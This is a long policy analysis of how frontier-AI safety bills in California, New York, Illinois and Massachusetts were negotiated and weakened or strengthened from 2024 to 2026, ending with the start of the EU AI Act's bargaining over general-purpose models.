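Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the study that Newsom had announced with his veto. Their working group published its final report on June 17, 2025.

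The report endorsed no bill, but it backed several duties that SB 1047's supporters had wanted. It recommended that developers disclose how they test for severe risks and what they do about them. It compared withholding this information to the tobacco industry's hiding what it knew about smoking and cancer. It also proposed mandatory incident reports from developers, voluntary reports from users, and protection for whistleblowers who reveal dangerous conduct, even if it is legal.

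Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener added many of these ideas to SB 53. His July 9 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the new duties as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law. Large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and risk assessments, and report critical incidents within 15 days.

The report made it easier for Wiener to ask for more. Newsom had complained in his veto message that SB 1047 lacked a basis in "empirical evidence and science," but he could hardly make the same complaint about the report's recommendations, because he had chosen the experts who made them.

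### What California added in July and cut in September

A week after Wiener's announcement, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter. Its analysis for the July 16 hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes. The most important was a requirement for yearly third-party audits from 2030, a date that would give the new auditing industry time to grow. The committee also required developers to say whether they could shut down a model under their control, but it did not require them to maintain that ability.

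According to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), the committee approved the bill by 9 votes to 0 despite industry objections. The bill cited the working group's support for outside risk assessments, but its own clause covered only whether developers followed their published protocols. It therefore required an audit rather than an independent evaluation of the models.

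The audits no longer appeared in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) floor analysis of the September 2 text. Nine days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a list of cuts made "to address opposition concerns," with the audits listed first.

| Provision | Wiener's text, July 8 | After the committee's changes, July 16 | Final text, September |
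|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Companies with the full set of duties | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Also had revenue above $100 million | Also had revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum fine | Unspecified | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees whose work concerns severe risks |
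| Assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Besides removing contractors, the changes to California's bill narrowed whistleblower protection for employees. The July version protected an employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The September version protected only employees whose jobs involved dealing with such risks, and they needed reasonable cause to believe that there was a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

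Some of the September changes strengthened the bill. The lower casualty figure extended it to more risks. In July, the committee had exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue, but the final text gave frontier developers of that size some duties, the same lighter ones it gave to all those with less than $500 million.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate accepted the changes by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. SB 1047 had drawn 16 opposing votes in the Assembly and nine in the Senate, so the much milder SB 53 met less opposition in the Assembly but almost as much in the Senate. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

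### Why Anthropic supported SB 53, and what critics said

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, after most of the cuts. It said it would have preferred a federal law but didn't think California should wait for one. It liked the bill's reliance on disclosure, and said the duties would formalize practices that it and other leading developers already followed. It argued that without a legal requirement, competition might push companies to disclose less.

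These are reasonable arguments for the law, but they also suggest that Anthropic expected compliance to be easy. In a letter that the California Legislature quoted, the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, and its allies likewise called the requirements minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily.

Critics thought California gave up too much for industry support. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the state had traded away safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them. The September list supports this account of the safety provisions, since the committee linked the loss of audits to opponents' concerns. The liability provisions were already gone by July, when Wiener's text relied on fines that only the Attorney General could seek.

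Despite the concessions, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill on September 11, and the California Chamber of Commerce still wanted more amendments. But the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

### New York's opening text

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on March 5, 2025. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes the bill as inspired by California's SB 1047. In a memo accompanying the bill, Bores said AI companies should have a safety plan, let a third party review it, and disclose major security incidents, and should not fire employees who report risks.

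Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) on March 27. It would have applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways.

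New York's opening draft was much stronger than SB 53's but milder than SB 1047's. It did not impose a shutdown duty, create a new regulator or mention perjury, so Bores and Gounardes had already left out several of the clauses that caused Wiener trouble.

New York's original draft set the maximum fine for a first violation at 5% of everything a company had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and at 15% for later violations. A later draft replaced these percentages with limits of $10 million and $30 million. For a company that had spent $200 million, the maximum fines stayed the same. For one that had spent $2 billion, they fell by 90%, from $100 million and $300 million. Hochul later obtained a second large cut for such a company, reducing the limit for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

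### When did New York drop its audits?

Published accounts disagree about when the audit clause was removed. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, attributes this to the amendments Hochul signed in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reported in June 2025 that legislators had already removed it.

The bill texts show that MultiState is right. The second draft, printed on June 3, still required a yearly audit, but the third, printed on June 9, did not. New York's Senate and Assembly passed the third draft on June 12 (PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* lists the dates). Cooley may have worked from the second draft, the only one with both an audit clause and fines of $10 million and $30 million.

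The June 9 draft also removed the whistleblower section. Bores's office told MultiState that New York's labor law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in question. Other cuts attracted less attention:

- Developers no longer needed a safety protocol before they began training their first large model.
- The bill no longer stopped companies from using contracts to shift their liability to customers.
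- A harm caused by someone misusing a model now counted against the developer only if the misuse was foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

The bill lost its audit requirement before Hochul made her counteroffer. MultiState reports that developers had raised concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits. Dropping them may have helped the bill through the legislature, but it left Bores and Gounardes with one less concession to offer when the governor asked for more. Similarly, Wiener made his largest concessions in 2024 before Newsom decided whether to sign SB 1047.

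Gounardes evidently wanted the audits and had not included them only as something to give up in negotiations. In May 2026 he introduced a separate bill to restore them. In his memo, which appears with the bill in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, he says the RAISE Act left a "significant gap" because nobody checks whether companies follow their own safety plans. Under the new bill, companies could choose their own auditors until 2029, provided neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, auditors would need state accreditation. The bill was still in committee in November 2026, although Illinois had by then approved its own audit requirement.

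### How chapter amendments helped the governor

MultiState estimates that Hochul has negotiated chapter amendments to about one in seven of the bills she has received, more than any of her predecessors. Chapter amendments are changes that a governor demands in return for signing a bill.

The timing also favors her. By custom, the legislature does not send a bill to the governor until she requests it, so she can leave a controversial bill until the end of the year, long after legislators have gone home. In 2023, the legislature passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June. She waited until late December to request the bill, and then vetoed it.

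The legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, but Hochul did not receive it until December 9. The delay mattered because it gave her the text of California's SB 53 to copy. In June, SB 53 was still a bill about whistleblowers and a computing cluster. By December, another Democratic governor had signed it into law and a leading AI company had endorsed it.

The earlier veto model helps show how much power this procedure can give a governor. In that model, a legislature that made the last offer could get a law of strictness 60 from a governor who wanted 30. If the governor makes the last offer instead, she can propose 30, and the legislators will accept because they prefer 30 to no law. The legislature's first draft doesn't affect either result.

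### Hochul's counteroffer

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. She treated this as her best offer, but legislators refused to weaken the bill that much, and the talks seemed to reach a stalemate. Legislative leaders eventually persuaded her to add several stricter terms. She signed the RAISE Act on December 19 on condition that the legislature rewrite it.

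The legislature did so early the next year. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the June text and replaces it. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, the Senate passed its version 58 to 1 on January 28, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026.

In the table, the 15-day deadline in Hochul's counteroffer comes from City & State. The other entries in that column are the terms of SB 53, on which she based her proposal.

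| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul's counteroffer | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of spending on computing power | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million for any violation | $1 million and $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Companies with the full set of duties | More than $100 million spent on computing power | More than $100 million spent on computing power | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
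| Third-party audit | Yearly | None | None | None |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| New state office | None | None | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

On three terms, the final law adopted one side's position instead of compromising. The legislators got the reporting deadline they wanted but lost completely on the release ban and the revenue threshold. The maximum fine for a first violation is the same as SB 53's. For repeat violations, the maximum is $3 million, which is much closer to Hochul's $1 million than to the legislature's $30 million.

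The new office was not in either side's earlier text. It can write regulations and require further reports from developers, whose fees fund its work. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their main owners with the office every two years. In California, a state department can only recommend that the legislature change the law's coverage.

Hochul's counteroffer evidently shaped the final law more than the first draft did, because both sides ended up editing her text. This resembles the eBay sales in which final prices were closer to the buyer's first offer than to the seller's list price. But Hochul could also veto the bill, so her success may be due more to that power than to anchoring.

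Such agreements are informal, so the legislature could have kept the stronger law by refusing to pass the second bill, though MultiState notes that no legislature has dared to do this. The June text was technically in effect for about a week. It was due to start on the ninetieth day after it became law, around March 19, and on March 27 Hochul signed its replacement, which postponed the start to January 1, 2027.

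### How much stricter is New York's law?

Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), highlights the 72-hour deadline, the higher fines for repeat violations and the new office. It also notes that developers must report an incident when they reasonably believe it has occurred, even if they are not certain.

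The final law applies the 72-hour deadline to fewer events than the June text did, so the deadline is less impressive than it looks. The June text would have required a developer to report the theft of a model if the theft provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, while the final law counts a theft only if it leads to death or injury. If thieves copied a dangerous model and nobody had yet been hurt, the June text would probably have required a report within three days, but the final law would not require one for the theft alone.

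The revenue threshold also narrowed the law. The June text would have applied in full to a start-up that had raised billions from investors and spent $500 million on training but earned only $50 million a year. Under the final law, that start-up must report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The state also can't fine it for failing to report an incident, because the clause on those fines covers only large developers. According to City & State, the June version would also have reached more companies in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower.

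Some parts of Hochul's rewrite went further than the June text. Large developers must publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The casualty threshold also fell from 100 people to more than 50. But these provisions came from SB 53, so they don't put New York ahead of California.

California's law is stronger on whistleblowers, since New York's final law has no section protecting them. SB 53 also took effect a year earlier, on January 1, 2026. Someone who thinks the main danger is that companies will hide problems from the public might reasonably prefer California's law, because employees are often the first to know about them. New York's advantage will depend partly on how its new office uses its rule-writing power.

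### Did the strong opening win New York's gains?

Several of New York's gains came from the first draft. The 72-hour deadline, the rule about reasonable belief, and the tripled penalty for later violations were all in the bill from March onward, though the penalty amounts fell. City & State describes the deadline as a reversal of Hochul's proposal, so legislators evidently fought to keep it.

Governor Hochul may also have found it easier to give way on a deadline because she had already removed the release ban, the cost-based threshold and most of the fines. Tradeable provisions are meant to work this way, but the negotiations were private, and no public record shows that she exchanged one clause for another.

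The new office is harder to credit to the opening draft, which did not propose one. Legislators might have asked for it in return for their concessions, or Hochul's staff might have wanted a regulator with experience of the industry's security problems. The Department of Financial Services already handles reports of cyberattacks on financial companies.

A milder bill might have won the same gains. If Bores and Gounardes had started with SB 53's terms and added a 72-hour deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a new office, Hochul might have signed the bill with few changes, since she eventually accepted all of those terms. But the sponsors could not have done this in March 2025, because SB 53 did not yet contain the terms that Hochul later copied.

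The strong opening also did not kill the bill, although many people had feared it would after SB 1047. SB 53 may be part of the reason, because it gave Hochul a safe alternative to a veto: she could sign a law that closely matched one the companies already had to obey. Without SB 53, she would have had to choose between vetoing the June text, signing it, and negotiating a new one from scratch.

For the same reason, the two states are not independent tests of a high and a low opening. If two house sellers ask different prices but the second buyer copies the first buyer's contract, the similar terms are little evidence of whether asking prices matter. The states also had different governors and procedures, and California is home to far more of the companies that the laws regulate.

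### Would SB 53 have passed without SB 1047?

California's weak opening in 2025 may have succeeded only because it followed a strong one in 2024. On this view, SB 1047 was the first demand in a two-year negotiation, and SB 53 was the concession. If so, even California is partly an example of a strong opening that led to a law.

The working group is the best evidence for this. If Newsom had not vetoed Wiener's first bill, he would have had less reason to commission the group's report, and Wiener would have lacked the recommendations that made his second bill hard to dismiss.

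SB 1047 also led Newsom to take a public position. In his veto message, he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted." After that, vetoing SB 53 would have been awkward, especially because it followed his own experts' advice. Wiener had also learned which clauses to leave out, and the committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor."

That contrast may have made the second bill seem more reasonable, as in the door-in-the-face experiments by Cialdini and colleagues. Wiener sponsored both bills, and both went to Governor Newsom. But the students in those experiments heard the second request right after the first, while Newsom received the second bill a year later. Any pressure he felt to return Wiener's concession had probably faded by then.

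The same events also support the view that SB 1047 put little pressure on Newsom if he expected Wiener to return with another bill. In the earlier model of repeated bargaining, a governor who expects a milder bill next year can safely veto the strong one. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed a law with no audits, no shutdown duty and much smaller fines.

A modest bill might also have passed in 2024. California would then have had transparency rules a year earlier, and Wiener could have spent 2025 trying to improve them. Newsom was already interested in AI risks, having ordered state agencies to study them in 2023. Leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments in 2024, and the EU had enacted its AI Act. These developments alone might well have led to a California transparency law.

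On the other hand, the working group reported that evidence of severe risks had grown even between its March 2025 draft and its final report in June, so a bill like SB 53 might have seemed less urgent in 2024. Wiener also expanded his bill just after Congress dropped a proposal to block state AI laws, which had been one reason for California to wait.

SB 53 would probably not have passed in the same form, or as early as September 2025, without SB 1047, because so much of it came from the report that followed that bill's veto. It is much less clear that the strong bill left California with a stricter law than a modest bill in 2024 would have. The final SB 53 mostly requires what the leading companies had already promised to do, and a sponsor might have obtained that much without a veto.

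The case also shows that a failed strong bill can help the next one, but one case can't show that this usually happens. Newsom could have vetoed SB 1047 without asking experts for an alternative, and Wiener could have given up or lost his seat. The research on Congress mentioned earlier found that policies that fail once tend to have poor prospects later. A sponsor who plans for a strong first bill to fail needs some reason to think the governor will want another bill.

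## Can a bill start from another state's law and become stricter?

Illinois did this in 2026, when its legislature took most of SB 315 from the California and New York laws and added the yearly third-party audits that legislators in both states had dropped. The Massachusetts Senate tried to add a bigger requirement, outside tests of the most capable models at least every 120 days. By early December the House had not agreed to it, and the bill will expire if it doesn't reach the governor by January 5, 2027.

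Copying an enacted law is nearly the opposite of opening with a strong draft. Suppose complying with California's law costs a developer 20 a year and an audit would cost another 4 (the numbers are invented). A bill requiring both in another state would have added 24 to the developer's annual costs if proposed in 2024, but only about 4 in 2026, because the developer was already paying the 20 to comply in California. Opponents could still fight the audit, but they could not easily argue that the rest of the bill was unworkable.

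The tactic also avoids a problem in the earlier veto model, where each small win makes a governor less willing to sign the next law. California's law reduced the cost of complying with a similar law in Illinois, but without the bill Illinois would still have had no frontier AI law of its own. Its governor evidently didn't conclude that California was already protecting everyone, though he could have.

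### How a lending bill became an AI bill

SB 315 started in January 2025 as an amendment to Illinois's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Meanwhile, other bills contained the AI proposals. Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) in February as SB 3312. Much like SB 53, it called for published safety frameworks, incident reports and a public computing cluster, named ILCompute. A House bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, combined third-party audits of large frontier developers with child protection rules for chatbots.

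On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's lending text with an AI bill. The amendment was SB 315's real opening position. It used New York's maximum fines and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and also required a yearly audit.

The bill then moved quickly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on May 21 and the House by 110 to 0 on May 27, sixteen days after the AI text first appeared. SB 1047 took more than six months to pass California's legislature. If Schattschneider was right that slow procedures help the losing side recruit allies, opponents in Illinois had much less opportunity to do so. But weak opposition can also make a bill move quickly, so the speed may be partly due to support the bill already had.

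### What Illinois gave up to keep the audit

Edly-Allen filed a second complete rewrite on May 19. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, it kept the audit but changed when it would start, who could perform it and how much the state could see.

| Provision | First AI text, May 11 | Rewrite, May 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of yearly audits | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Requirements for auditors | Follow best practices | Also follow accepted auditing standards, show competence and have no financial interest in the company |
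| Auditors' access | Unredacted materials as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, but the company can insist on review at its offices and restrict notes and copies |
| State's access to the audit report | Everything except what federal law protects | The company can also hide trade secrets and security-sensitive details |
| Private lawsuits for breaking the act | No mention | No right to sue |
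| Registration with the state | None | Yearly, with fees to cover the cost of running the law |
| City and county rules on frontier models | No mention | Only the state may regulate them |

The delay was a concession, since it removed a year of audits. The clause on private lawsuits was probably a smaller concession, because the May 11 text already let only the Attorney General seek fines. The new rules for auditors made the bill stricter. Under the May 11 wording, a company could arguably have hired an auditor in which it owned shares.

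The changes that protected companies' secrets are harder to judge. An auditor who can't take notes freely will find it harder to document a problem, and state officials will see only the redacted report. But the auditor can still read the unredacted documents, and a company can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

The rewrite also addressed two disputes from SB 1047. It clarified that a company that trains a model is not the frontier developer of a version that an unrelated person later modifies. It also let companies comply by following equivalent federal rules, which helps with the complaint about duplicating federal work. The federal rules had to require similar third-party audits, so companies couldn't avoid an audit this way.

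Some of these changes came from the bill's supporters. Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the amendments on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and companies' secrets addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. Sue Rezin, a Republican senator, became a chief co-sponsor the day after Edly-Allen filed the rewrite. Edly-Allen made her largest concessions within eight days, before most people had heard of the bill, while Wiener had made his in August 2024, after months of public argument.

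### When the Illinois law takes effect

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on July 7, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

Accounts of the law also give different starting dates, because it has two. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, when large developers must register with the state. The duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028. The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, which is true of those two duties but not of the whole act.

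Delaying the framework changes little in practice, since California already requires the same companies to publish one, but delaying the audit matters more because no other state requires one. A company that first passes the revenue threshold after 2027 gets 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315. This was a large change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 partly because it feared a patchwork of state laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that OpenAI now endorses the shared state template as a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism."

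Edly-Allen could meet much of OpenAI's old objection to a patchwork of state laws by copying other states' definitions and thresholds. If three states use the same ones, a company can comply with all three laws through one program. The Center Square reports that Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, described the bill as nearly the same as the New York and California measures.

Several trade associations still opposed it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) lists NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, which argued that the audit was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. Ninia Linero of TechNet, another industry group, told a committee on May 20 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about compliance.

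The NYU center finds this argument weak because the 2028 start gives auditors time to prepare and the audit only checks whether a company follows its own published framework. But the center also says that some frameworks are too vague to audit. If a company writes that it "may" consult outside experts, it complies whether or not it consults them. The Illinois audit will therefore be only as demanding as the frameworks companies choose to write.

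The opponents failed even though the Trump administration, as Levi and colleagues note, strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. No Republican in the Illinois House voted against the bill. Governor Pritzker also favored the bill and wrote on the evening of the House vote that he looked forward to signing it.

### The rival bill on liability

Another opening proposal in Illinois, SB 3444 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*), would have favored developers by limiting their liability for harm. OpenAI supported it and Anthropic opposed it. Both companies supported SB 315, which became law without any such limit.

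Edly-Allen's rewrite of SB 315, filed in May, leaves existing legal rights and remedies unchanged. It bars private lawsuits only for violations of the act itself. Someone injured by a model can't sue the developer for skipping an audit, but can still bring any claim Illinois law already allowed.

If SB 3444 was an anchor, it had no visible effect on the text of the law, though it could have helped in other ways. Legislators may have found SB 315 more reasonable because they had seen a bill that favored developers, or OpenAI may have accepted the audit more readily because SB 315 created no new liability. Both ideas are guesses, since the bill's published history shows no trade of this kind.

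### Massachusetts asked for a lot, then less, then more

Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold filed *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (S.37) on January 17, 2025, less than four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill plainly followed SB 1047's final text. It used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, $10 million threshold for modified models, reasonable care standard and 72-hour reporting deadline. It also included a shutdown duty, identity checks on large customers of computing clusters and a yearly outside investigation of compliance.

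Finegold softened one part, the maximum fines. His bill capped them at 5% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones, half the percentages in the June text of SB 1047.

The technology committee's redraft, S.2630, kept the title but was otherwise a different bill. The Massachusetts Legislature's copy has a filing date of October 8, 2025, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53. The redraft follows SB 53 almost clause by clause and includes a version of California's computing cluster, called MassCompute. The committee dropped the shutdown duty and the outside investigation, and extended the reporting deadline to 15 days.

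The redraft, S.2630, also capped fines at $1 million per violation. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, that was down from a maximum of $50 million for a first violation under S.37. But S.37 allowed those fines only after harm or when a violation posed an imminent threat, while S.2630 let the Attorney General fine a company for failing to publish a required document. The redraft was therefore stronger on enforcement before harm, but much weaker overall.

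In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate put frontier AI rules into a large economic development bill. The version that reached the floor required safety frameworks and let the Attorney General sue. On July 23, Senator Rush offered an amendment that added much more, *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026). Senator Will Brownsberger's page *Economic Development Bill* lists it among the amendments the Senate adopted.

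| Provision | S.37, January 2025 | S.2630, October 2025 | Senate bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check of compliance | Yearly | None | Yearly |
| Independent evaluation of a model's dangers | None | None | At least every 120 days |
| Company's own public report on its models' risks | Redacted safety protocol only | Summary with each new model | Full report, updated at least every 180 days |
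| Effect of finding an unreasonable risk | Company may not release the model | No ban on release | State can't use the evaluation to halt development |

The demand therefore fell after S.37 and then rose again, but not to its original level. S.37 would have restricted what companies could release, while the 2026 text lets outsiders judge how dangerous the models are and tell the public. Under that text, a company could receive a terrible evaluation, publish it and carry on, although customers, investors and courts might react.

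Rush's amendment took most of the wording of its yearly audit from Illinois's SB 315, which Pritzker had signed 17 days earlier. It added a requirement that evaluators get access to a company's most capable models and assess each type of catastrophic risk and the models' ability to automate AI research. The evaluators would also review the company's risk report and state publicly whether they disagreed with it.

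The amendment also went further than Illinois on independence. Before taking the job, an evaluator would have to certify to the Attorney General its funding and its other work for the company. The Attorney General would set standards for evaluators and explore licensing them, and could publish ratings of their work. This partly answers the complaint from Illinois that the necessary auditors didn't exist, since it gives the state a role in creating them.

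### The Massachusetts deadlock

The other two veto players, the governor and the House, had not asked for these rules. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that Governor Maura Healey left AI safeguards out of her original economic development bill. The House version, which passed by 148 votes to 2 according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026), contained no frontier AI rules.

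The addition also divided the companies that had agreed on Illinois. Anthropic called the Senate text "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to follow the Illinois law instead, arguing that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect people against the risks that worried legislators. Donnie Fowler of OpenAI compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and reassembling the engine. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* also puts Google at odds with Anthropic.

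By August 2026, OpenAI's moderate alternative was a law with yearly audits, which shows how far the debate had moved. The Illinois law had raised the starting point for the next state, but it had also made it respectable for opponents of anything stricter to argue for going no further.

On July 30, the two chambers appointed six negotiators, including Finegold. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the talks were still going on December 3. The House's budget chief said legislators might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiation, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. In November, the House majority leader had said he didn't expect to finish every bill, according to *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026). Sponsors must start again with any bill that doesn't reach Healey by January 5.

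The AI rules may not be what is holding up the bill. It also includes $575 million in borrowing and a disputed change to a voter-approved tax rebate law, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). Eleven other bills were also stuck. If this one expires, its expiry alone will not show that the Senate asked for too much on AI.

Putting the AI rules in a larger bill helps Finegold because the House can't get its economic development money without a deal, which gives it a reason to accept clauses it would ignore in a separate bill. But the Senate's negotiators can also trade the AI clauses for something unrelated. An obvious compromise would be to keep the yearly audit and drop the evaluations, which would give OpenAI the Illinois model it prefers. The negotiators will probably have to change the dates in any case, because Rush's amendment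 starts both duties on January 1, 2027, four days before the session ends.

Finegold has kept arguing for state action. In the fall, he called AI regulation a federal priority but said states should step in, according to *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026).

### Did small steps work, or had the politics changed?

Illinois is good evidence that a copied bill can add one requirement, but weaker evidence that copying is why the requirement succeeded. The audit requirement failed in California and New York in 2025 and succeeded in Illinois in 2026. By then, OpenAI had moved from opposing SB 1047 to backing a stricter version of the later state laws, and Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53 without audits, now supported audits. Their support made it harder for the trade associations to claim that audits would cripple the industry.

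Models had also become more capable. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic argued after the House vote that "enforceable accountability" mattered more as models grew more powerful. In June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, which suggests that worry about them had spread to people who disliked state regulation. Nobody has measured how much these developments affected the votes in Illinois, but a legislator in 2026 had more reason to take severe risks seriously than one in 2024.

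Massachusetts helps to separate these explanations a little. Its Senate acted in the same summer, with the same models on the market and much of the same borrowed text, but asked for more and lost OpenAI's support. So the change in politics did not make every addition acceptable to the companies. Both companies supported a small addition but split over a large one, as an advocate of small steps would expect. With only one state on each side of the comparison, though, this could easily be a coincidence. The larger step will also have been worth taking if the Massachusetts evaluations become law.

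Finegold's strong opening in S.37 is a more direct test of anchoring, and it shows little sign of an effect. The committee replaced his text with California's instead of bargaining down from it. When audits came back in 2026, Rush took the wording from Illinois, not from S.37. An enacted law from another state seems to have influenced the Massachusetts bill more than the sponsor's first draft did.

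The laws that Illinois copied came partly from strong openings, so the whole sequence can't be credited to modest ones. Illinois copied a 72-hour deadline that New York's legislators had to fight for. A sponsor who wins a clause in one state may therefore be winning it for several others, so a risky opening may be more valuable than its effect on a single law suggests.

Copying another state's law also carries over what that law lost before it passed. The May rewrite in Illinois kept California's $500 million revenue threshold and narrow whistleblower protections, and it counted the theft of a model as a reportable incident only if it led to death or injury. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* would have counted thefts whether or not anyone was hurt, but the House passed its bill without any frontier AI rules.

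## How did opening positions fare in the European Union?

The European Parliament opened by proposing stricter rules for general-purpose AI models than national governments wanted. It got most of what it asked for on the largest models, but developers of smaller ones do not face the toughest duties. France, Germany and Italy tried late in the talks to replace the rules with codes of conduct, and largely failed. Among the frontier AI laws passed so far, the EU's AI Act is therefore probably the best evidence for opening ambitiously. But the launch of ChatGPT changed the debate halfway through, and Parliament never asked for a shutdown duty like the one in SB 1047.

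### How the EU bargains over a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first proposal. The directly elected Parliament and the Council of national governments each adopt their own version. Negotiators from both then settle a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Parliament and the Council must both approve the result, but no president or governor can veto it.

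Anyone can read what each side wanted before the trilogues began. In a US state, only the sponsor has to publish a bill, and a governor may bargain in private, as Hochul did. EU negotiators usually work from a table with the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's texts in adjacent columns and the compromise in a fourth, so they can see the opening demands until the end. In Massachusetts, by contrast, a committee could discard Finegold's draft and start from California's.

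### From no rules to strict ones

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI. Software that screens job applicants, for example, would count as high-risk and face strict requirements. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many different purposes.

In December 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes. But the requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them in a further legal act, over which national governments would have the final say. A company could avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith.

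BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, opposed even this mild version. It pointed out that the Commission's draft had left out general-purpose AI and warned that Europe would lose access to systems that use it in high-risk areas.

National ambassadors agreed on the Council's text on November 18, 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament adopted its position on June 14, 2023, when general-purpose AI was front-page news. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers.

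Parliament's text, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, covered "foundation models", an earlier name for much the same thing. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It would also have to evaluate the model by suitable methods, such as involving independent experts, and examine the training data for bias. These duties applied to foundation models of every size, including those that developers gave away.

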